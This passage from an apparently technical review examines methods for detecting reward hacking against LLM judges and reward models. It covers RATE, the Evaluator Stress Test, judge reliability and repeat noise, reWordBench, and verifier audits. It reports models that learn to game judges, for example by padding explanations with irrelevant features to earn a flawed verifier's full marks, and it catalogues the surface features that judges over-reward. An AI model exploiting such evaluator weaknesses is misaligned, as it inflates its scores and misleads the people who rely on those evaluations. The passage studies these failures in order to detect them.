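On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The gap for length was so wide that Reber and colleagues suggest "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive measurement. Longer answers in a dataset are often better in other ways, and the naive method counts the effect of those other qualities as an effect of length. The researchers also tested a reward model that NCSOFT built to reduce length bias and other faults in an earlier model. By RATE's measure, length bias had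 fallen less than the naive comparison suggested, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

The added facts in longer rewrites are unlikely to explain why the length effect shrank, because a judge that values facts would make the measured effect larger. Layout effects can be large even when the length effect is small. Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of responses with RATE's double rewrite. The judges they tested preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs and the one with more list formatting in 89.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. Human raters often liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of the list pairs.

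### Checking each rewrite

In EST, Akter and colleagues keep a rewrite only if it passes automatic checks that its meaning has not changed. One check uses Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings of the original and the rewrite must have a cosine similarity above 0.85, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

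The other check uses an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. EST requires this probability to be above 0.7 in both directions. Summaries must also keep more than 80% of the key entities, such as names.

In the LLM experiments, 94.2% of format perturbations and 91.7% of content perturbations passed. False positives were about three times as common when a rewrite failed, at 18.3% for format and 19.1% for content, compared with 6.2% under the standard checks. Akter and colleagues then varied the thresholds:

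| Checks | Similarity above | Entailment above | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.75 | 0.60 | 68.2% | 82.1% | 14.8% |
| Standard | 0.85 | 0.70 | 74.2% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.85 | 80.1% | 71.3% | 3.1% |

Moving from lenient to standard checks looks worthwhile, since it more than halves the false positives while lowering recall by 3.5 points. Moving from standard to strict halves the false positives again but lowers recall by another 7.3 points. Under the 10% limit for intervening in training, 100 entirely honest responses would trigger an intervention about nine times in ten with the lenient checks and less than once in a thousand with the strict ones.

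Recall probably falls because the rewrites most likely to pass a strict check are those that changed least, and a small change in layout moves the score less. The rows may also cover different mixtures of responses. The precision, recall and false positive rate imply that 28% of responses were gamed in the lenient row, 18% in the standard row and 15% in the strict row. These shares should be equal if all three rows covered the same responses. Gamed responses may be harder to rewrite faithfully, so that stricter checks remove more of them, but Akter and colleagues do not discuss this.

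For doubtful rewrites, they recommend that people check 50 samples per checkpoint. With lenient thresholds, this lowered the false positive rate to 4.2% and left recall at 76.8%. Their rule for summaries needs correcting because it calls for a human check whenever the original is more than half as long as its summary, which is true of almost every summary.

### What the checks let through

Akter and colleagues found 23 rewrites, 2.6% of the total, that passed the checks even though human raters saw a change of meaning. Most came from heavily compressed summaries. Across these 23 rewrites, the correlation between the gaming score G and the human labels fell to 0.31. With so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The paper doesn't report the correlation for rewrites that kept their meaning.

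The real number of missed changes may be higher. Akter and colleagues also had people examine 100 rewrites of each kind, and reported 87% "equivalence agreement". This could mean that raters found 87% of the rewrites equivalent to the originals, or that they agreed with the automatic verdict 87% of the time. Either way, too few rewrites failed the checks to account for the remaining 13%. If the samples were representative, at least 5% of all rewrites passed the checks even though people noticed a change of meaning.

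A change of meaning is easier to overlook when much of the surrounding text is also new. Kaliutau planted one small change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four prompted language models then judged whether the meaning was intact. They wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding sentences had also been reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages without the rewording and 60 of 77 with it. In one wrong approval, it described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but still approved the passage.

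A short checklist covering certainty, frequency, scope and similar points cut DeepSeek's wrong approvals to 1 in 78, but it may also make judges too strict. With the checklist, another model, GLM 5.3 Flash, accepted only 69 of 77 harmless copies that differed from the original by a heading, which is the kind of change EST needs to make.

EST uses embeddings and entailment instead of a prompted judge, so Kaliutau's rates do not apply to it directly. But Laban and colleagues found a similar weakness in embeddings, which often gave damaged documents high similarity scores because the documents still looked like the originals. Among documents close to their original length, a standard embedding model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.4 with a detailed comparison of the contents, and a GPT-5.4 judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47.

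These errors also weaken EST's theoretical guarantee. Akter and colleagues derive a minimum for how much the judge overrates a response, on average, when G is above the threshold τ:

average overrating ≥ τ / (1 − τ) × Δcnt − δ.

Here Δcnt is the content sensitivity, and δ, which can be as large as 0.15, allows for rewrites that changed the response's true quality. With τ at 0.6 and δ at 0.15, the minimum is 1.5 × Δcnt − 0.15, which is positive only if the content sensitivity is above 0.1. In the paper's summarisation experiment, the content sensitivity was 0.08. If that figure and δ are on the same scale, the minimum is −0.03, so the formula does not guarantee any overrating.

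*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) has human annotators ignore the surface feature that the rewrite added and decide whether the response that was better before the rewrite is still better on substance. This is closer to what gaming detection requires than checking whether the meaning is unchanged.

### Different faults, different remedies

Double rewriting and filtering correct different errors, so neither can replace the other. A copy with a few corrected typos should pass EST's checks, and because EST's sensitivities are single-rewrite differences, they include any points the copy gains for spelling. Double rewriting removes that gain but can't detect when a particular rewrite has changed a fact. An occasional wrong fact has little effect on an average over thousands of responses if it is equally likely to push the average up or down, but it can decide the verdict on a single response.

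An evaluator can therefore rewrite twice and check both rewrites. Smaller edits should also help. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first has a model check whether the attribute applies to the response, then points the rewriter to the passages that show it. Two models graded how well the edits preserved everything else, though one of the graders, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits.

Yang and colleagues propose a third approach, which is to accept that every edit has side effects and measure them separately. For each targeted edit, they make a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words, then test whether the targeted edit has a larger effect than the paraphrase. When they reanalysed a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect real effects. When a model had to decide whether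 a biography described a professor or a nurse, changing the person's gender to female reliably shifted the model towards "nurse".

Matching the size of the edits matters because larger edits can change more answers. On one medical question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of a model's answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. EST's content perturbations are paraphrases, but Akter and colleagues do not match them in size to the format perturbations. Content sensitivity could therefore exceed format sensitivity simply because a thorough paraphrase changes more words than a light change of layout.

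### Flagging a single response

RATE's theorem concerns averages over many responses, but its proof first shows that the double-rewrite difference for a single response, averaged over the rewriter's random choices, equals the attribute's effect on that response. An evaluator could therefore in principle judge a single response by repeating the double rewrite and averaging the results. If the difference typically varies by 0.3 points between repetitions, averaging five independent repetitions would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.13. That is precise enough to detect an effect of 0.3 but not one of 0.1, and each repetition takes more computation.

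Reber and colleagues print the scores of eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o rewrote to be longer or shorter, then rewrote again to reverse the change. With one rewrite, the longer version scored higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. With two rewrites, it scored higher in five cases and lower in three, and the average difference was 0.002. Individual differences with two rewrites ranged from −0.009 to 0.010, so the sign for any one answer is very little evidence of how length affects the score.

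A badly defined attribute can make the result much worse. One chatbot reply called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup, although the reply was labelled negative in the data. GPT-4o rewrote the reply to call the soup "wonderful" and then, when told to make it negative again, "disappointing". The second rewrite was much more negative than the original, so the double-rewrite difference was 0.052, compared with a single-rewrite difference of 0.002. People can catch such cases by comparing the two rewrites directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people do this, collecting three judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute.

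Another difficulty in detecting gaming is that restored formatting may not match the original. The gamed responses in Su's experiment had distinctive blocks labelled "Key context". If a rewriter turned such a block into plain prose and then restored some structure, it might produce ordinary bullets. The comparison would then show how the judge reacts to the rewriter's formatting instead of the formatting that training produced.

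Double rewriting cannot correct both halves of EST. Bullets can be turned into paragraphs and back, but a paraphrase has no opposite, and an extract has discarded the material needed to reverse it. Correcting only the format sensitivity would leave the other term in G uncorrected.

A simpler correction uses the copies EST already has. A rewriter produced both the paraphrases, which keep the original layout, and the format perturbations, which change it. Subtracting the average score of the format perturbations from that of the paraphrases gives Δfmt − Δcnt, and the original's score cancels out, as it does in RATE. If both kinds of rewrite have the same, additive side effects, this difference isolates the effect of layout with only one rewrite per copy. It is 0.43 for Akter and colleagues' bulleted response and −0.07 for their concise summary. Matching the paraphrases to the format perturbations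 by size, as Yang and colleagues do, would make the assumption about side effects more plausible.

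## Whether the judge is steady enough to measure with

A judge may give the same response different scores. If rescoring a response often moves its score by 0.3 points, a drop of 0.3 after reformatting is only weak evidence that the formatting mattered. A judge can also react too little to changes of substance. Content sensitivity will then be low for honest and gamed responses alike, and the gaming score G will tend to be high for both. An evaluator needs to check for both faults before trusting G.

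### Invariance and responsiveness

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set out two properties that a good judge needs. One is invariance, which means that the verdict stays the same after an edit that doesn't affect the correct verdict. The other is responsiveness (the paper's term is construct sensitivity), which means that the verdict changes after an edit that does. Each is a probability:

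S = P(verdict stays the same, after an edit that should not matter)

R = P(verdict changes, after an edit that should matter)

Whether an edit should change the score depends on what the judge is grading. More formal wording should not affect a score for accuracy, but it can affect one for tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it should change the score, because changing "some" to "all" can make a claim false, while rewording a whole paragraph can leave the claim intact.

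A judge that always returns the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both are useless, but averaging S and R would give each a score of 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately. They argue that earlier research on judges focused on S.

The experiment tested judgments of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim more certain, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only the layout, the register or the order of the clauses. One language model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that the facts were unchanged. Three people then read the original and edited sentences, without knowing which was which, and decided whether either claimed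 more than the evidence supported.

The human step was necessary. In an earlier version, an edit passed only if the checking model also classified it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 valid strengthening edits, and each time it described the change but classified it as unimportant. Keeping that rule would have limited the test of judges to changes that a model could already detect.

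The two kinds of control edit that made sentences longer also failed the human check. Chen and colleagues required annotators to agree at least 75% of the time, but they agreed only 40% of the time on one kind and 69% on the other. The model that wrote the edits often added phrases such as "as is often observed", which assert something new. Filtering out those phrases fixed this, but one annotator still thought that a more precise description changed the claim. This is a problem for detecting gaming, because padding is the most common form of gaming and also the one where people find it hardest to agree that the meaning hasn't changed.

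A judge that often changes its verdict will seem responsive, so to compare judges fairly, the researchers asked each one for a grade and chose a cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or above. Across seven judges, S averaged 0.945 and R only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, but even its verdict stayed the same after more than two in five of the edits that should have changed it. Llama 4 Scout had an R of 0.093. Strengthening a quantifier changed the verdict 44.5% of the time and removing a hedge 21% of the time, compared with 2.9% for changing the layout.

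These judges react to substance, since edits that mattered changed the verdict almost six times as often as edits that didn't. But about two thirds of the edits that mattered left the verdict unchanged. That figure may slightly overstate how often the judges miss a change, because a judge might detect a small one without changing its verdict.

High agreement with human labels doesn't show that a judge responds to substance. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that saw only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. They picked the response people had preferred 67.4% of the time on MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%, and the labelled winner 62.4% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. RewardBench's designers tried to control for length by capping the length of preferred responses, but this made the shorter response the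 right choice in 59.7% of pairs.

Developers often try to make judges more reliable by taking a vote among several judges or several verdicts from one judge. Chen and colleagues predict that voting will raise S but not R. They have not yet tested this.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

Dev and colleagues' Judge Reliability Harness also tests both properties. It tests responsiveness with a "label flip", which rewrites a response to clearly break the grading rules while keeping the topic and structure. It tests invariance by changing the response's spacing, paraphrasing it, making it longer or shorter, or resubmitting it unaltered. The harness then reports how often the judge's score matches the expected one.

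The table shows the average for four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On Fortress and HarmBench, the judges mostly give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response is harmful, while on Persuade they grade a student essay from 1 to 6.

| Test | Fortress | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% | not run |
| Blank lines between paragraphs | 72.5% | 61.7% | 35.0% |
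| Extra spaces within lines | 82.5% | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| Indentation | 80.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 72.5% | not reported | 47.5% |
| Same text again | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |

On Fortress, the judges caught only half of the label flips, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of layout do more harm than paraphrases, but the evidence for this is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The last row of the table shows that the judges gave unchanged essays the expected grade only 37.5% of the time, so results of 35% to 52.5% after a change of spacing are no evidence that the spacing mattered. On Fortress, paraphrases did more damage than any layout change. HarmBench is the only one of the three where layout looks clearly worse than both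 paraphrasing and repetition. The samples are also so small that a single text can move a judge's result by about ten percentage points.

The size of the errors on the essays is more informative than the share of exact matches. Averaged over the four judges, grades were off by 0.83 points when the harness repeated the same text, 0.5 points after extra spaces and 0.68 after indentation. Changing the blank lines raised the average error to 1.3 points, so this is the one layout change that seems to have had an effect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the error rose from 0.4 to 1.3. (The paper's text puts the lowest paraphrase result on these essays at 40%, but its table gives 50%.)

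### Repeat noise

To tell whether a change affected a judge's score, an evaluator has to compare the shift in score with repeat noise, the variation that appears when the judge scores the same text again. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) made this comparison with a benchmark of 880 items. It reworded the judge's instructions instead of the response, but the same logic applies to either. Each judge saw an item under two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and then saw each version again unchanged. The researchers took the rate at which verdicts agreed across the two wordings and subtracted the rate at which they agreed on unchanged repeats.

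Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on four tasks. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points when they checked facts, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Many of the judges came from the same few developers and might share faults. After allowing for this, the researchers could confirm a loss of more than two points only for coherence and facts. Collapsing the coherence ratings to "high" and "low" removed about 59% of the loss, so much of it came from the five-point scale.

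Almost all the judges ran at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness, yet their agreement with themselves ranged from 63% to 100%. At the same setting, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, their most responsive judge, reproduced its own grade only 41% of the time.

Subtracting the noise can also mislead. On the coherence task, verdicts from one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash matched 62.8% of the time across wordings and 63.0% of the time on identical prompts, a loss of 0.2 points. Llama 3 8B's verdicts matched 66.8% of the time across wordings and always matched on identical prompts, a loss of 33.2 points. The subtraction makes DeepSeek look far less sensitive to wording, even though its verdicts changed slightly more often than Llama's when the wording changed.

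A short calculation explains this. Suppose that a judge answers "yes" with probability p under one wording and q under another. The two verdicts agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting the average agreement for identical prompts leaves

expected difference = −(p − q)².

If rewording moves the probability from 0.7 to 0.5, agreement falls by only 0.04. A very consistent judge has probabilities near 0 or 1, so any change of verdict produces a large difference between p and q. The difference is usually smaller for a noisy judge, because its probabilities are closer to 0.5. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results from judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task, which excluded 11 of their 98 results.

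Noise also depends on how the evaluator runs the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and inside an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches of 50 and did not allow control of the temperature. On coherence, the judge's agreement with itself fell from 99.8% when run directly to 68.4% in the harness. The apparent loss from rewording also fell, from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the judge was less reliable. An evaluator should therefore measure repeat noise in the same set-up that will score the perturbed responses.

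Some recent judges are steadier. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine frontier models on items chosen to be difficult to judge. Their verdicts changed 2% to 9% of the time, averaged over exact repeats, adding random characters to the prompt and swapping the order of two arguments. On a five-point scale, however, the study counted a verdict as changed only if it moved by two points or more, so a judge could score well and still be noisy enough to hide a format sensitivity of a few tenths of a point.

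### How often to score the original

EST subtracts average scores instead of counting matching verdicts. Noise doesn't shrink these differences on average, but it makes each estimate less certain. The uncertainty is easy to calculate if the noise in each score is independent and has the same standard deviation, σ.

An evaluator scores the original m times and scores K perturbed copies once each. The original's average then has a variance of σ²/m, and the copies' average has a variance of σ²/K. When one independent average is subtracted from another, their variances add, so the standard error of the sensitivity is

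SE = σ × √(1/m + 1/K).

Suppose σ is 0.5 on a ten-point scale and there are five copies, as in EST. If the judge scores the original once, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √1.2, or about 0.55. If it scores the original five times, the standard error falls to 0.5 × √0.4, or about 0.32. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously when it is at least twice its standard error, which would require a drop of 1.1 points in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

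Akter and colleagues' procedure scores the original only once (m = 1), which wastes much of the information in the rewrites. The standard error then can never fall below σ, however many rewrites are scored. Increasing the number of rewrites, K, from 5 to 50 would lower it only from 0.55 to 0.505, while scoring the original four more times would lower it far more. For a fixed total number of scorings, the standard error is smallest when m and K are equal.

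The problem is worse for G because both sensitivities use the same original score. If that score happens to be too high, format and content sensitivity both look larger than they are. In the denominator of G, which adds the two sensitivities, the original's noise counts twice. With one scoring of the original and five copies of each kind, the denominator has a standard error of

0.5 × √(4/1 + 1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 1.05.

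If a response has a true format sensitivity of 0.3 and a true content sensitivity of 0.1, the denominator should be 0.4, but normally distributed noise would make it negative about 35% of the time. Scoring the original five times lowers this to about 23%, which is still too high for a verdict on one response. The original's score cancels out of the simple difference Δfmt − Δcnt, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.32 however many times the judge scores the original.

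Reusing an old score can also introduce a bias. Suppose a developer generates eight equally good responses, keeps the one with the highest score and then tests it for gaming. With σ at 0.5, the winning score will be about 0.7 points too high on average, by luck. Any copy will probably score lower, even if the judge ignores formatting. Discarding the score used for selection and scoring the response again removes this bias.

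The formula assumes that the copies differ only because of repeat noise. Real rewrites also differ from one another in wording and quality. If this adds variation with a standard deviation of ω, the standard error becomes

SE = √(σ²/m + (σ² + ω²)/K).

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time, so σ is close to zero. Scoring the original again then helps little, and only more rewrites can reduce the error. For a prompted judge, both terms usually matter.

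To estimate σ, an evaluator can score a few dozen responses several times each and pool the variances. Averaging over 100 independent responses divides the standard error for a single response by ten, giving 0.055 with one scoring of each original and 0.032 with five. An average drop of 0.1 points would be hard to distinguish from noise with one scoring but fairly clear with five.

### Reward models that flip after small edits

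A reward model can give identical text the same score every time and still be unsteady. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. They used 28 kinds of edit, including paraphrases, typing errors, spaces around punctuation and renamed variables in code. For most kinds of edit, they altered both responses in the same way. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer might fairly lower its score, but adding them to both answers should not change which one is better.

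The reward models' preferences often flipped. The benchmark itself also had a flaw, because in every pair of maths answers the correct response put its final answer in a box and the wrong one put it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, so it had apparently been relying partly on the format. Some of the more adversarial edits pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The models' rankings changed too. Among the seven that score responses directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

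Wu and colleagues' remedy was to train a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases. If s is the human rating of response y, and y′ is a paraphrase of it, training minimises the average of

(R(x, y) − s)² + α × (R(x, y) − R(x, y′))².

The first term keeps the score close to the human rating. The second, with α set to 10, penalises any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The first term is needed because a model that gave every response the same score would incur no penalty from the second.

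The training also helped with edits that the model had not seen. On ordinary chat, the altered versions lowered a standard model's accuracy by 15.3 percentage points and the consistency-trained model's by 7.9. The drop shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points on difficult chat and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning. These smaller drops partly overstate the improvement because the consistency-trained model was less accurate on the unaltered pairs to begin with, scoring 90.5% on ordinary chat compared with 93.6% for the standard model. It was still more accurate on the altered pairs in three of the four categories, all but safety.

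Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses. A language model judge, Llama 3 70B, preferred the consistency-trained model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B had also written the paraphrases used for training, so an independent judge or human raters would have made this evidence stronger.

Consistency training complicates EST in two ways. If some paraphrases accidentally change a fact, the reward model learns to ignore the change, which could lower its responsiveness. A model trained to ignore paraphrases will also have lower content sensitivity, which could raise G even if the judge has become harder to game. Anyone who adopts such a model should therefore choose a new threshold.

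### Auditing a judge before training

Developers can also look for exploitable weaknesses in a judge before they train a model against it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where they could calculate the true quality of a response exactly. Rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a language model had to explain each decision. The features had only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could work out which features had determined the outcome. Their exact verifier rewarded explanations that cited those features and left out irrelevant ones.

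They then built flawed verifiers. An outcome-only verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. A sufficiency verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones, so an explanation could earn full marks by citing every feature.

The audit used constructed probe texts for 60 cases. Some explanations were accurate, some gave only half the reasons and some padded the answer with every feature. Others gave only the decision, the wrong decision or only irrelevant features. The audit measured selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two texts with different true rewards. A tie counts as half an error.

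The outcome-only verifier's selection error was 0.504, no better than chance, because it gave the same score to good and bad explanations of the right decision. The sufficiency verifier's error was lower, at 0.208, but its mistakes favoured a specific behaviour that a model could easily learn.

Arunkumar and colleagues next trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier. Every run started with a true reward of 0.731. The table shows the first run for five of the verifiers, including one that misread each feature's presence or absence 30% of the time.

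| Verifier | Selection error | Final true reward | Features cited, start to end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| 30% noise | 0.308 | 0.641 | 5.1 to 4.5 |

The sufficiency verifier gave the trained model an average score of 0.940 on new cases, although the model's true reward had fallen to 0.667. In one explanation, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. A second run produced even more padding. The recall-only verifier, which rewarded relevant features without penalising irrelevant ones, had the same effect. The explanations did not get longer, so a check on word count would have missed the padding.

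Selection error alone did not predict which verifiers would cause padding. The outcome-only verifier had the highest error but did not cause padding. The model nearly always named the right decision, so all its answers to a question usually got the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The noisy verifier did more damage to true reward than the sufficiency verifier, but it did not cause padding either. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore combine selection error with two other measurements. One is whether the verifier overrates or underrates the probe texts on average. The other, which requires a short trial run, is how often it gives every answer in a group the same reward.

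They repeated the experiment with different software, a second model family and several other changes. The sufficiency verifier lowered true reward relative to the exact verifier in all ten new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven, and the number of cited features rose each time. But the damage was between 0.017 and 0.096, much smaller than the original average of 0.218. Changes to numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and the amount of training did not explain the gap. A formula that had predicted the damage from selection error needed very different constants. Overrating verifiers still did more damage than underrating ones, although the size of that difference remained uncertain.

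Training on real access policies did not test the result properly, because the policies' decisions usually depended on only one or two features and the model was already good at explaining them. Even with the exact verifier, 85 of 150 steps produced no update. None of the flawed verifiers did measurable damage.

No program can calculate the true quality of a summary or a piece of advice, so people would have to decide which of two probe texts is better. The audit can also find only the weaknesses that its probe texts cover. Arunkumar and colleagues included a padded text among their six types, and an evaluator who left it out could have missed the flaw that the model went on to exploit.

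## How well the method has detected gaming in experiments

Most of the evidence for the Evaluator Stress Test (EST) comes from one study by its developers, Akter and colleagues. Their full detection system, which combines EST with two other detectors, caught about 75% of the responses that people had labelled as gamed, and about 72% of its flags were right. EST accounts for only a small part of that performance. Some of the paper's tables also contradict one another.

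### The language-model study

Akter and colleagues trained models on four tasks: summarisation, following instructions, handling unsafe requests, and writing long answers with citations. For each task they used two sizes of Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), two training methods (DPO and RLHF) and two judges (GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B), which makes 32 combinations in all. They sampled responses from each combination at ten checkpoints.

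Three people labelled 1,200 instances, 300 for each task, and at least two of them had to agree on a label. Their agreement was good, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. About 17% of the instances were gamed, and the share was highest for unsafe requests, at about 20%. The paper does not include the raters' instructions. If they mentioned bullets and headers, a detector built around layout would have had an advantage.

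The full system converts the outputs of three components into probabilities, then combines them. The components are EST, a correlation tracker that compares the judge's scores with people's, and a reasoning detector that looks for answers that become more accurate while their reasoning gets worse.

### Two sets of overall results

The paper's abstract gives a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, for an F1 of 0.763. Some of its tables give an overall precision of 71.7% and recall of 75.2%, for an F1 of 0.734. The abstract's figures are identical to those for just one of the 32 combinations, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to write summaries for GPT-4.

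One table gives the higher figures as the overall result for eight rows, which cover different tasks and judges. One row equals the overall result, and the other seven are lower. That is impossible for recall, because overall recall is an average of the rows, weighted by how many gamed responses each contains. The eight rows also match the results for the smaller model trained with DPO, so they leave out three quarters of the study.

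According to an appendix, the lower figures are for a threshold of 0.5 and the higher ones for 0.6. This explanation can't be right either, because raising the threshold only removes flags and so can't increase recall. Other tables also give the lower figures for a threshold of 0.6. The lower figures are safer to quote because, with 17% of responses gamed, they imply a false positive rate of about 6.1%, close to the 6.2% that Akter and colleagues report.

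The 32 individual results look too regular. Each combination has about 37 labelled instances on average, about six of them gamed, so one extra miss would lower recall by around 16 percentage points. Yet recall stays between 72.5% and 80.1% in all 32. F1 is also higher with DPO than with RLHF in every matched pair, always by 0.010 to 0.017. Independent samples this small would vary far more. The figures may come from a larger or pooled sample, but the paper doesn't describe one, so the differences it reports between tasks, judges and model sizes deserve little weight.

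### What perturbation adds

Akter and colleagues compared their system with simpler detectors on the same labelled instances. The hardened judge in the table has a prompt designed to make it harder to game.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Response length | 0.534 |
| Layout features, such as bullets and headers | 0.565 |
| Disagreement between reward models | 0.687 |
| Correlation tracker alone | 0.694 |
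| Hardened judge | 0.700 |
| Full system, including EST | 0.734 |
| Full system with a hardened judge | 0.789 |

The paper gives 0.534 as both the F1 and the AUROC for length, and 0.734 as both the F1 of the full system and the AUROC of the gaming score G by itself. Two different measures are unlikely to match to three decimal places twice, so one set is probably mislabelled, and there is no dependable overall figure for how well G works alone. The label also changes how informative length appears. An F1 of 0.534 would make it fairly informative, since flagging every response would give about 0.29. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random gamed response higher than a random clean one, so an AUROC of 0.534 is barely better than guessing.

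The scores for some of the paper's other baselines are hard to interpret because those baselines are not detectors. For example, the paper reports precision and recall for Kullback–Leibler regularisation, which is a training penalty, without explaining how it was used to flag responses.

Removing EST lowers the system's F1 from 0.734 to 0.694, which is the best estimate of its contribution. Removing the correlation tracker instead lowers F1 to 0.706, and removing the reasoning detector lowers it to 0.714. In another passage, however, Akter and colleagues report losses of 0.042 and 0.031 for those two detectors. By those figures, the correlation tracker would matter slightly more than EST, whose removal lowers F1 by 0.040.

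In a sample of 1,200 responses with 205 gamed, the full system would catch about 154 gamed responses and raise 61 false alarms. Without EST, it would catch about 145 and raise 68 false alarms. EST would therefore catch about nine more gamed responses and prevent about seven false alarms. This is a real benefit if it holds up, but the paper reports a variation of 0.03 in F1 between random seeds and no test of whether EST's gain could be due to chance.

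The system without EST also has the same reported precision and recall as the correlation tracker alone. It should still include the reasoning detector, which supposedly adds 0.020 to the full system. Either that detector contributes nothing without EST, or the paper reports one experiment under two names.

EST should do best on gaming that depends on format, and a separate breakdown supports this. EST caught 76.4% of such cases, compared with 48.2% for the correlation tracker, although the tracker did far better on stable exploits. The tracker's overall recall on the labelled instances was 70.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the 48.2% unless little of the gaming in them depended on format. If so, EST had few chances to help in this study, and it could contribute more when the judge strongly favours bullet points.

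Hardening the judge raised the full system's F1 by 0.055, more than EST contributed, and cut the share of gamed responses from 19.2% to 12.4%. A developer with limited time might therefore start with the judge's prompt, as Su did after the jump to 95%.

### New tasks, judges, models and perturbations

When Akter and colleagues calibrated the system on one task and tested it on another, F1 was between 0.709 and 0.728, compared with 0.728 to 0.734 when the task stayed the same. Switching judges lowered F1 from 0.734 to 0.713 or 0.718, depending on the direction of the switch. With thresholds set on the smaller Llama model, F1 was 0.741 on Mistral-7B and 0.727 on Qwen-2-7B, compared with 0.732 on the Llama model.

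These small losses are encouraging for the system as a whole, but they don't show that G transfers equally well. The correlation tracker uses human scores from the new setting, and those scores may account for much of the system's performance there. The comparison between model families may also mix different judges or training methods. The figures for Llama-3-70B closely match those for the combination of DPO and GPT-4, which had the highest F1 on every task, but the paper doesn't identify the judge or training method behind the Mistral and Qwen figures.

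Another experiment isolates EST better because it changes only the perturbations. Akter and colleagues made three kinds that they had not used in developing the method: switching between formal and casual language, reordering sentences that did not depend on each other, and adding or removing connecting words such as "however". With the threshold still at 0.6, F1 fell from 0.734 to 0.709.

They describe this as a drop of only 2.5 points (0.025 F1). But the system scores 0.694 without EST, so the new perturbations reduced EST's contribution from 4 points to 1.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 brought F1 back up to 0.721, which suggests recalibrating the threshold whenever the perturbations change. Using the old and new perturbations together gave the best F1, 0.748. A more varied set may depend less on any one weakness in the judge, though this result comes from a single comparison.

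The new kinds of edit can also change the quality of a response, which should stay the same. A casual tone can make a formal summary worse, and removing "however" can hide a contrast between two claims. A change in score after such an edit is therefore weaker evidence of gaming than a change after bullets are turned into paragraphs.

### Early warning

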